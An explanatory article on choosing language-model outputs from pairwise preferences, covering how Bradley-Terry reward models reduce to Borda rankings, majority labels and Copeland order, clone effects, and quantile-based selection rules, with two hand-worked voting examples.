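# Choosing AI outputs from pairwise preferences: rankings, quantiles and fitted reward models

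## Comparisons, scores and two worked examples

Preference learning improves a language model using judgements about which of its answers are better. Once the model has learned to predict text, its developers show pairs of its answers to people, or to a second model that stands in for people, and ask which answer in each pair is better. Most developers then use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single numerical score. They either train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score.

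Choosing an answer doesn't require building a score. Other rules use only the order of preference, such as how often an answer wins, where it places in a tournament, or which mixture of answers no other mixture beats on average. When everyone ranks the answers alike, all of these rules pick the same one. They can pick different answers when annotators disagree, when preferences are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), or when one mistake matters far more than another. These differences arise from what a comparison contains and what the fitted score adds to it.

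### What a comparison records

Each record holds a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer the annotator preferred. It doesn't include the annotator's reason or how close the choice was. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert describes a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and an eight-point scale, from the early days of Anthropic's Claude models, that has no option for a tie. In practice, almost everyone reduces these graded judgements to a chosen and a rejected answer before training.

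Pairwise comparisons need a rule for ties. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. When a person judged two clips equally good, the label gave each clip half the weight. When the person could not compare them, the researchers excluded the pair from the data.

Enough records on the same pair yield a preference probability, P(A over B), which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A to B on a given prompt. If 60 out of 100 annotators prefer A, then P(A over B) = 0.6 and P(B over A) = 0.4. Developers can rarely observe this probability directly, because real datasets typically contain one comparison for any given pair (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025, *Beyond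 Ordinal Preferences*). A method therefore has to estimate it by generalising from other prompts and answers.

A single comparison gives ordinal information, which is which answer is better, while cardinal information also includes how much better. A preference probability measures the share of people who prefer one answer to another, so it isn't a cardinal measure of quality even though it is a number between 0 and 1. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two cases. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone will prefer sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both probabilities are close to 1, although only the improvement in medical advice could save someone's life.

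### Why developers ask for comparisons

Cardinal information would be useful, and the direct way to get it is to ask people for ratings. To score a single answer between 0 and 1, though, a rater needs to know what a 0.6 looks like, which depends on what the model is capable of and which other answers it might have given. People mostly lack such an absolute sense of quality, but they can judge two answers against each other.

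Ratings also have to be both sensitive and consistent, and these demands conflict. For training to reward small improvements, a rater must give a slightly better answer a slightly higher score. But training also compares scores given on different days, so the rater's standard must not drift by even that small amount. In a direct comparison, the rater judges the two answers against each other, so any drift in the standard affects both equally.

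Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They tested both kinds of label using a program that knew the true reward of every clip, and trained a reward model on either the program's comparisons or the exact total reward for each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the size of the reward varies so much there that the totals are hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better. Because the program made no rating errors, the experiment shows that comparisons are sometimes easier for a reward model to fit, but it doesn't test whether people give comparisons more consistently than scores.

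*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested comparisons against scoring with human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal work products for 30 tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality, and practising lawyers judged them by comparing pairs and by marking each one against a task-specific rubric. The comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for the rubrics, and took less than half the time. The gap is much smaller when counted judgement by judgement, at 0.669 against 0.542. A rubric is also a checklist, so the checklist, rather than scoring itself, may explain some of the gap.

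In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image aesthetics, annotators used the 1-to-5 rating scale differently. One annotator's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of ratings that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Annotators' rankings agreed somewhat better with the group's when they compared images in pairs (correlations of 0.777 to 0.923) than when they rated them (0.714 to 0.870).

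Model judges show the same pattern in their agreement with each other. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two model judges assessed six candidate replies in each of 300 situations. They agreed on which of two replies was better 87.7% of the time when they compared replies with a reference, and 74.6% when they scored each reply separately. By the paper's estimate, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about seven judge calls per reply with separate scores and 1.6 with comparisons.

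Two judges can agree and both be wrong, though, and the evidence on such errors favours scoring answers separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers, rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked four open models to judge again. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the models compared the answers and in about 9% when they scored them separately. On another set of prompts, where both answers obeyed every formatting instruction, separate scores were identical 85% to 93% of the time, while models comparing the answers declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases. Comparing answers seems to magnify any difference between them, relevant or not. Separate scores may be steadier partly because they are coarser. A judge that gives most adequate answers the same mark is hard to distract, but its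 scores also provide very little information for training. The case for comparisons therefore looks stronger for human raters than for model judges.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard pipeline for language models took shape in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). In the second paper, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts.

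Stiennon and colleagues first collected pairs of summaries. They sampled summaries from their starting model, which had already learned from human-written summaries, and from other sources, then paid labellers to pick the better one in each pair. The public dataset contains 64,832 of these choices. A model viewed as a rule for choosing answers is called a policy, and the starting model is called the reference policy.

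The next step is to fit the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r. To connect the numbers with the choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. One justification comes from the economics of choice. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by supposing that a person perceives each answer's true score plus random noise and picks the answer with the higher total. The noise is independent for each answer and follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape.

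Fitting means choosing r so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and training lowers its average over the dataset. If the reward model already puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it has the pair the wrong way round by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly strong. Christiano and colleagues added a further assumption, that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people slip even when the difference is glaring and the plain formula lets errors vanish as the gap grows.

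The formula uses only differences in score, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The formula also links the probabilities for different pairs, because the odds multiply under Bradley-Terry. If P(A over B) = 0.7 and P(B over C) = 0.6, the odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 2, so the odds of A over C must be 3.5 to 1, a probability of 0.78. Those two probabilities fix the third even if annotators who compared A with C directly would prefer A at a different rate.

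With the scores in hand, a developer can train the policy. The usual objective is to maximise

average r(answer) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference policy's, and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model had its training. The objective has an exact solution: the probability of each answer under the reference policy, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.5, an answer that scores 1 point above another gains on it by a factor of about 7, and one that scores 2 points above gains by a factor of about 55. So the size of the gap, and not just its direction, decides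 how the policy spreads its answers.

The alternative is best-of-N, which samples N answers from the model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It involves no training. The size of the gaps between scores has no effect, so any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the returned answer the same.

The pipeline works well enough that it is still used. People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples. Some of this was due to longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered the preference for the trained models by about 5 points. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model after its first stage on raw text, still includes a round of reinforcement learning against a reward model. That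 reward model was openly available and needed no new human labels.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the chosen and rejected answers with the same logistic loss, but without a separate reward model. It replaces the score with an implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference policy's.

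### What "without a reward model" can mean

People can use the phrase "without a reward model" loosely or strictly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the similar phrase "without reward learning" for RLHF methods that optimise the policy directly from feedback. DPO fits that description, although it still assumes a score for every answer, its implicit reward. In the strict sense, a method has no scalar score for answers and selects an answer, or a distribution over answers, directly from the votes or preference probabilities.

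In a looser sense of the term, a pairwise judge replaces the reward model. The judge is also a model, often a large one, but it compares two answers and picks the better one instead of scoring each separately. It can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

The phrase can also cover methods that keep a scalar score but use only its order. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) scores a group of answers to the same prompt with an ordinary reward model, without fitting a new one, and keeps only the ranking. The top answer gets a training signal of +2, the bottom one −2, and the rest fall at equal steps between. Suppose four answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0. The usual method for groups (GRPO) subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives roughly −0.6, −0.6, −0.5 and +1.7, so training treats the first three as nearly the same. GOPO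 gives −2, −0.67, +0.67 and +2. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the fourth answer really is so much better than the others. Choi and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on comparisons gets the order right more reliably than the distances. *RRC* (2026) also builds its training rewards from rankings, using generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement, as the source.

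### Two worked examples

The rules are easiest to tell apart in examples small enough to work by hand. Both examples below use one prompt and three answers, A, B and C.

In the split example, 100 annotators fall into two camps.

| Annotators | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |

The preference probabilities come from counting the annotators who prefer each answer in a pair. Each entry is the share of annotators who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

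| | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 0.4 | – | 1 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0 | – |

Every annotator in this example is consistent, and the only difficulty is that their preferences differ. A majority prefers A to each of the other two outputs, but 40 people rank A last, while nobody ranks B last.

The cycle example starts from the probabilities, whoever or whatever produced them.

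| | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| **B** | 0.3 | – | 0.6 |
| **C** | 0.55 | 0.4 | – |

Majorities prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever answer a developer returns, a majority would prefer one of the others, but a lottery over the three with suitable probabilities can do at least as well as any alternative it is compared with.

Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce either table. In the split example, P(B over C) = 1, which would require an infinite gap between the scores of B and C. In the cycle example, the probabilities for A over B and B over C are the same as in the calculation above, so the formula gives 0.78 for A over C, but the table has 0.45. A reward model fitted to either set of comparisons will still give the three answers scores that rank them. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, it ranks them by their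 average preference probability against the comparison pool.

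## What a fitted reward model computes from comparisons

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to either worked example must get some of the preference probabilities wrong. Its ranking follows the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

The Borda score of an answer is its average preference probability against answers from the comparison pool, the collection from which the developer draws pairs for annotators. If answer z makes up a share d(z) of the pool, then

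Borda(y) = Σ d(z) · P(y over z), summed over every answer z in the pool

When an answer meets a copy of itself, the result is a tie and counts as 0.5.

### The Borda theorem

The theorem assumes an idealised fit, in which the developer knows every preference probability, draws both answers of each pair independently from the same pool, and can set each answer's score without affecting the others. If the Bradley-Terry fit has finite scores, it ranks the answers exactly by Borda score, whether or not the Bradley-Terry assumption is true. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof.

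Start with one answer, y, and raise its score slightly. For each opponent z, the loss changes at the rate

d(y) · d(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)]

The bracket is the difference between how often the model predicts that y beats z and how often y really does. At the minimum, these changes must cancel across all opponents, because otherwise a small move in r(y) would lower the loss further. Dividing by d(y) leaves

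Σ d(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ d(z) · P(y over z) = Borda(y)

So the model can be wrong about every single pairing, but it gets each answer's average win rate exactly right.

Replacing r(y) on the left with a variable t gives a function f(t). Every answer is compared with the same pool, so f is the same for all of them, and it always rises with t because σ does. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score. The argument doesn't require the preference probabilities to follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for average win rates back to Zermelo (1929), who assumed that the formula held.

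The proof requires every answer to be compared against the same pool. Suppose annotators in the split example never compare A with C, and compare the other two pairs equally often. The fitted model can then match the results for both pairs by scoring A about 0.41 above B and letting C's score fall without limit. A ranks first, even though B has won 70% of its recorded comparisons and A only 60%. Real datasets leave out most pairs, so the theorem describes the method's target when data is plentiful, and an actual reward model can depart from it.

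### Solving the split example

If A, B and C are equally common in the pool, their Borda scores are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. These scores leave out ties between identical answers, which doesn't affect the order here. With A's fitted reward fixed at 0, solving the equations numerically gives about 0.305 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Pair | True preference probability | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
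| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The fit predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. A developer who returns the answer with the highest score would return B, although a majority prefers A to each alternative. The fit still matches each answer's average win probability. A's two predicted probabilities add up to 1.2 and B's add up to 1.4, the same as their true probabilities.

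B comes first because everyone prefers it to C, while A beats C by only 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and add the classic complaint that it can reward blandness. B is the compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Whether it is also the better choice depends on how strongly the two camps feel, which their comparisons don't record.

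If training the policy reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, answers with higher Borda scores have a higher ratio of final probability to probability under the reference policy. The top-scoring answer may still not be the most likely one, because the reference policy may have given it very little probability.

### Majority labels and the Copeland order

Many developers collect several votes on a pair of answers but keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. They then fit the reward model as if a 60–40 split were unanimous. The Borda theorem still applies, but every preference probability is now 1 or 0, so an answer's average depends only on how many majority contests it wins.

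An answer's Copeland score is the number of other answers it beats by majority. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that an unrestricted fit to one majority label for every pair ranks answers by this score. A Condorcet winner, which is an answer that beats all the others by majority, has the highest possible score and therefore comes first. This property is called Condorcet consistency.

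In the split example, A has a Copeland score of 2, B has 1 and C has 0, so a reward model fitted to majority labels ranks A first. The winner changes because majority labels discard the margins of victory. B's unanimous win over C and A's 60–40 win over C now each count as one win, and B led only because of the difference between those margins. Whether this result is fair to the 40 annotators is a separate question. The loss has no finite minimum here, because widening every gap between scores always improves the fit. A small penalty on large scores sets the scale without changing the order.

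### How the comparison pool decides the winner

Now let the three answers take up shares a, b and c of the pool, and go back to the full preference probabilities.

Borda(A) = 0.5a + 0.6b + 0.6c

Borda(B) = 0.4a + 0.5b + c

Because the shares add up to 1, B's score minus A's is 0.5c − 0.1. B comes first when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and A comes first when C makes up less, however the rest is divided between A and B. C can never come first, because everyone prefers B to it.

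Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the general reason. They show that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to minimising the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. When no set of scores can match the true probabilities for every pair, the fit loses accuracy on the rare ones. When some set of scores can, the best fit matches every pair that appears, whatever the weights. They also show that such scores exist if, for example, the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two separate sources, one good and one bad. Developers can arrange this when they generate comparisons artificially, but when the comparisons come from annotators who disagree, such scores may not exist.

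A language model can shift the answers' shares of a sample by paraphrasing one of them. Suppose a developer samples ten answers, five of them A, four B and one C. The Borda scores are 0.55 for A and 0.50 for B, so A comes first. Then the model produces two paraphrases of C, which annotators judge just as they judge C. C's share rises to a quarter, the scores become 0.56 for A and 0.58 for B, and B comes first, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

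Social choice theorists, who study rules for combining votes, call such near-duplicates clones. Halpern and colleagues point out that exact copies are easy to merge, but models tend to write the same answer in many slightly different ways. They define a method as robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy of an answer barely changes any existing score, and if the copy scores nearly the same as the original. The standard fit does not meet this definition.

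*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a weighted loss to fix this. The method places the answers in an embedding space, where similar texts sit close together, then picks random points in that space and assigns each one to the nearest answer. An answer's weight is the share of points assigned to it, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. Near-duplicates share roughly the points that a single answer would receive, so in the example the three versions of C would together carry about the weight that C had alone.

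The proposal has a proof of robustness, which assumes that preference probabilities change smoothly across the space, and a small synthetic test, which used neural networks as reward models and answers from GPT-4o mini. Adding clones significantly changed the standard fit's scores for answers about art and romance, while the weighted fit's scores stayed about the same.

But a stable winner isn't necessarily the right one. The weights are still shares of a pool, now measured by volume instead of frequency. B wins if C's region covers more than a fifth of the embedding space, and A wins if it covers less. A developer could therefore change the winner by switching to another embedding, again without any change in people's preferences.

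Majority labels work better in the split example because a Condorcet winner stays first whatever the shares are, though not every set of answers has a Condorcet winner.

### Solving the cycle example

With equal shares, the Borda scores in the cycle example are 0.575 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.475 for C. The fitted scores are 0 for A, about −0.34 for B and −0.27 for C. Both sets of scores give the order A, C, B.

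| Pair | True preference probability | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| A over C | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Any ranking of three answers in a cycle must contradict at least one majority. The fitted order A, C, B contradicts two, since most annotators prefer B to C and C to A. The order A, B, C would have contradicted only the 55% majority for C over A. The fit balances averages, so A's large win over B raises A's score and pulls B's below C's.

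The pool has even more influence here than in the split example. When one answer dominates the pool, the answer that beats it comes first. If the pool is 80% B, 10% A and 10% C, A comes first. If 80% is C and the other two have 10% each, B comes first, and if 80% is A, C does.

Majority labels don't help much. Each answer wins one contest, so if all three have equal shares of the pool, they get the same score and the choice depends on how the tie is broken. Unequal shares remove the tie, but only because some answers are more common in the pool than others. If C makes up half the pool and the others a quarter each, B comes first because it beats C.

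### Ranking a pair against everyone's view

As long as each annotator is consistent, the unrestricted fit can't rank a pair against the view of every annotator. Doing so would be much harder to defend than reversing a 60–40 majority, which is at least a defensible compromise. If everyone prefers y to y′, then anyone who prefers y′ to some third answer must also prefer y to it. So y does at least as well as y′ against every other answer and beats y′ directly, which gives y the higher Borda score and, by the theorem, the higher fitted score.

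Real reward models compute scores from shared parameters instead of fitting a separate score for each answer, so they can score answers that nobody has judged. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, a linear reward, which multiplies each feature of an answer by a fitted weight and adds up the results. They prove that for the Bradley-Terry loss, and for a broad class of other convex losses, there are answers and annotators for which the best linear fit scores one answer above another that every annotator prefers. This happens even though each annotator's own ranking comes from a linear reward and the fit uses every annotator's full ranking.

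Their construction starts with three answers on which two groups of annotators completely disagree, then adds a near-copy of each. All the annotators prefer one of the copies to its original, but the two differ so little that this comparison barely affects the loss, and the larger disagreements determine the reward model's weights. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof gives the wrong weights for one annotator, but that the result holds after a correction.

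*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler explanation. When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss penalises a large gap between the two rewards in either direction, which in effect limits the overall size of the weights. Within that limit, the fitting process assigns weight where it lowers the loss most.

The effect can occur with a single annotator if the budget is imposed directly. Suppose there are three answers with two features each: X = (1, 0), Y = (0, 0) and Z = (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, so X is worth 0.5, Z is worth 0.05 and Y is worth 0. The fitted reward is linear, and the squares of its two weights must sum to 1. Both comparisons with X depend mostly on the first feature, so the best-fitting weights are about 0.998 and 0.055. Z then scores −0.094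 and falls below Y, although the annotator prefers Z to Y.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur when the reward model is more flexible, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Raising the degree only increases the number of answers their polynomial construction uses. Better data can help. Under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions, but few real datasets are likely to meet that condition.

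These existence proofs don't show how often the failure happens. Nasipuri and colleagues measured it on the Habermas Machine dataset, in which each person in a group of five ranked four model-written statements. They turned the statements into fixed embeddings and fitted a linear Bradley-Terry reward to 500 questions at a time. The fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs and 22.71% of the pairs with a non-unanimous majority. Their method, which directly penalises such reversals, cut these rates to 0.44% and 1.72% with the same embeddings. Most of the reversals therefore came from the loss and weren't forced by the linear form.

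The 2.24% figure is more informative, because a Borda-like method will contradict some majorities even without any restriction. Both figures cover only the answers used for fitting, so they don't measure the error rate on new ones. The embeddings also stayed fixed, but developers often train them together with the final layer.

With many annotators, few pairs are unanimous, which limits the damage from reversals in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with systems that judge answers by a short list of principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If each principle counts as a voter, unanimity is common, and a reversal gives the higher reward to an answer that is worse on every principle.

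### When the right order is enough

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) accepts that a reward model's fitted probabilities are wrong but argues that this doesn't matter. It assumes that every answer has one true reward and that annotators make more mistakes when two rewards are close. A learned score is then good enough for best-of-N if it is order-consistent, meaning that it ranks answers in the same order as the true reward.

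On this view, the Bradley-Terry formula is optional. Sun and colleagues replace it with an ordinary classifier, which learns to predict whether an answer won or lost its comparison without seeing the opponent. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. In more than 12,000 runs with six base models, they trained both kinds of reward model and used them to pick the best of 500 answers. With 40,000 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better above that rate. Comparing answers to different prompts also improved the results, mostly because two answers to the same prompt were often too similar for the model to learn much from them.

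The experiments support the claim that the formula is replaceable, but replacing it with the classifier doesn't fix the Borda problem. The classifier estimates an answer's chance of beating a random opponent from the pool, which is the answer's Borda score. With unlimited data and no restrictions, the classifier and the Bradley-Terry fit therefore rank answers identically, and both would put B first in the split example.

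The defence also assumes that a correct order exists. The annotators in these experiments were other reward models, each with a single score for every answer, plus simulated noise. In the split example, the 60 and the 40 aren't giving noisy readings of one true reward, so there is no correct order against which to define order consistency.

Even where a true order exists, it is enough only for methods that ignore the size of the gaps between scores, and training with a KL penalty depends on those gaps. With β = 0.1, the gap of 0.305 between B and A multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about 21. Doubling all the scores keeps the order but raises that factor to about 450. A developer can offset a uniform stretch by adjusting β, but no single β can undo the effect on the policy of stretching some gaps more than others.

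### When majority consistency survives

Xiao and colleagues offer a different defence, that ordinary data may already produce the Copeland order. Developers usually pay for only one label per pair. If every pair of answers to a prompt gets exactly one label, each recorded preference probability is 1 or 0, as with majority labels. An answer that wins all of its recorded comparisons then ranks first in the standard fit. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this explains why RLHF works well despite its theoretical failings. They call the property "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on labels.

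The guarantee covers the labels in the dataset, which may differ from what most annotators want. If a fresh, randomly chosen annotator labels each pair in the split example, A comes first only when it wins both of its comparisons, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. B always beats C, so it comes first whenever it beats A, which has probability 0.4. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three labels form a cycle and the fit gives every answer the same score. So A, the true Condorcet winner, comes first less often than B. If one annotator labelled all three pairs, A would come first 60% of the time.

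Generalisation probably weakens the argument further. A reward model is trained on many prompts at once, and across similar prompts, answers like A may beat answers like B about 60% of the time. Because the model uses the same parameters for all these prompts, it then fits something close to the 60–40 split, which moves its ranking back towards the Borda order.

Collecting several votes on each comparison and training on the majority's choice avoids relying on a single label, which may be unrepresentative by chance. Xiao and colleagues prove that this guarantees both Condorcet consistency and respect for unanimous preferences when the fit is unrestricted and the annotators' rankings are complete and consistent. For linear models, Ge and colleagues show that training on majority labels recovers the majority's ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can express it. But they also prove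 that any linear rule that uses only majorities must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference, because it treats a unanimous vote the same as a narrow one.

To get both properties, Ge and colleagues fill the ranking from the top. At each position, their rule considers the answers that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. The rule assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from some linear reward. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the rule returns nothing when no linear reward respects all the unanimous pairs. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and don't claim that it outperforms existing RLHF methods.

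## Win rates and quantiles as the measure of quality

A developer can avoid relying on the gaps between fitted scores by replacing each score with the answer's position, from 0 to 1, among the answers the reference policy would give to the same prompt. An answer at 0.9 is at least as good as 90% of those answers.

### The quantile reward

For a given prompt and a score r, the quantile reward of an answer y is

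Q(y) = the probability that r(y′) ≤ r(y), where y′ is a fresh answer from the reference policy

Suppose the reference policy has four equally likely answers, which score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0. Their quantiles are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the last answer scored 0.31 or 500, its quantile would still be 1. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves every quantile the same, because the definition depends only on which of two answers scores higher.

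When the reference policy has many possible answers and no two tie, Q is uniform between 0 and 1. For example, the answers with Q below 0.3 are the lowest-ranked 30% of the policy's output, so the chance of drawing one is 30%, and the same reasoning works for any other cutoff. A developer therefore knows how the rewards are distributed on every prompt, whatever the original scores were.

### Quantiles from comparisons and from scores

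A developer can also measure an answer's position without any score by comparing it with answers from the reference policy and recording how often it wins. This win rate is the answer's Borda score with the reference policy as the comparison pool. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition to whole policies, where the win rate of one policy against another is the average probability that the first policy's answer is preferred when each supplies one answer.

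If everyone agrees on a single ranking without ties, the win rate equals the quantile. Once annotators disagree, the two come apart. In the split example, with A, B and C equally likely under the reference policy, the values are as follows. (The win rates include ties between identical answers.)

| Answer | Win rate from comparisons | Quantile from the fitted reward's order |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.67 |
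| B | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The fitted reward ranks B above A, so the quantile treats B as better than A without qualification, although 60% of annotators prefer A. The gap between B and A is a fifth of the gap between B and C in win rate, about a fifth in fitted Bradley-Terry score, and half in quantile. Taking quantiles of a fitted reward therefore discards the evidence that A and B were close.

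In the cycle example, the win rates are 0.55 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.48 for C. A has the highest win rate, but most annotators prefer C to A, so win rates no longer work as a ranking. They also cluster around one half instead of spreading evenly from 0 to 1, so results that rely on uniform quantiles don't apply.

Munos and colleagues point out that a pairwise judge, unlike a reward model, is largely insensitive to which answers it was trained on. But when a developer averages the judge's verdicts over a set of opponents, the result depends on which opponents were chosen.

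### Three ways to select by quantile

When quantiles are uniform, we can calculate exactly how much a selection rule improves the answers and how far it moves the policy. Let u be an answer's quantile, and let w(u) be the factor by which the rule multiplies the answer's probability. The expected quantile after selection is the integral of u · w(u) from 0 to 1. The KL divergence from the reference policy, in nats, is the integral of w(u) · ln w(u) over the same range.

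Best-of-N returns an answer with a quantile below u only if all N samples fall below u, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives w(u) = N · u^(N−1), and the two integrals become

expected quantile = N / (N + 1), KL = ln N − (N − 1) / N

Another rule picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's answers. A system that selects this way is called a quantilizer. It multiplies the probability of every answer in the top fraction by 1/q and drops the rest. The selected quantiles are uniform between 1 − q and 1, so

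expected quantile = 1 − q/2, KL = ln(1/q)

The third rule, exponential tilting, is the exact solution of KL-penalised training when the quantile serves as the reward. It has w(u) = e^(u/β) / Z, where Z, the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to 1:

Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1)

expected quantile = 1 / (1 − e^(−1/β)) − β, KL = (expected quantile) / β − ln Z

The table sets the rules to the same expected quantile and gives the KL divergence of each in nats.

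| Expected quantile | Best-of-N | Top fraction | Exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.43 (N = 3) | 0.69 (q = 50%) | 0.41 (β = 0.28) |
| 0.80 | 0.64 (N = 4) | 0.92 (q = 40%) | 0.62 (β = 0.21) |
| 0.90 | 1.31 (N = 9) | 1.61 (q = 20%) | 1.30 (β = 0.10) |
| 0.99 | 3.61 (N = 99) | 3.91 (q = 2%) | 3.61 (β = 0.01) |

Tilting maximises the expected quantile minus β times the KL divergence, so no policy with the same expected quantile can have a smaller divergence. Best-of-N comes very close to this minimum, although it has to generate N answers for every one it returns. Sampling from the top fraction gives a divergence about 0.3 nats higher than either.

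The top-fraction rule is better by a different measure, the most that a rule can multiply any answer's probability. At an expected quantile of 0.8, it makes no answer more than 2.5 times as likely as under the reference policy, while best-of-4 can make an answer 4 times as likely and tilting 4.8 times. If one in a thousand of the reference policy's answers is harmful, sampling from the top 40% returns a harmful answer at most 2.5 times in a thousand, even if the judge wrongly ranks all the harmful answers at the top. The rule also never returns an answer from the bottom half, which best-of-4 does 6% of the time and tilting 8%. The figures for the top-fraction rule assume that the developer knows where the top 40% begins. A developer who doesn't know can choose at random from the best four of ten samples, which gives an expected quantile of 0.77 instead of 0.8.

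### Training toward a win rate

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method from Azar and colleagues, tilts the reference policy by win rates instead of quantiles. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, IPO maximises

average P(y over y′) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where y comes from the policy in training and y′ from a fixed opponent. Each answer's weight in the solution is e^(win rate/β). If the opponent is the reference policy itself, the reward is the win rate defined above, which is how *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the method.

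*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes a general objective that first passes each preference probability through a non-decreasing function. The "identity" in IPO's name refers to its choice of the identity function, which leaves the probability unchanged. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, using the log-odds function instead gives ordinary reward maximisation, because the log-odds of P(y over y′) equal r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over opponents leaves r(y) minus a constant.

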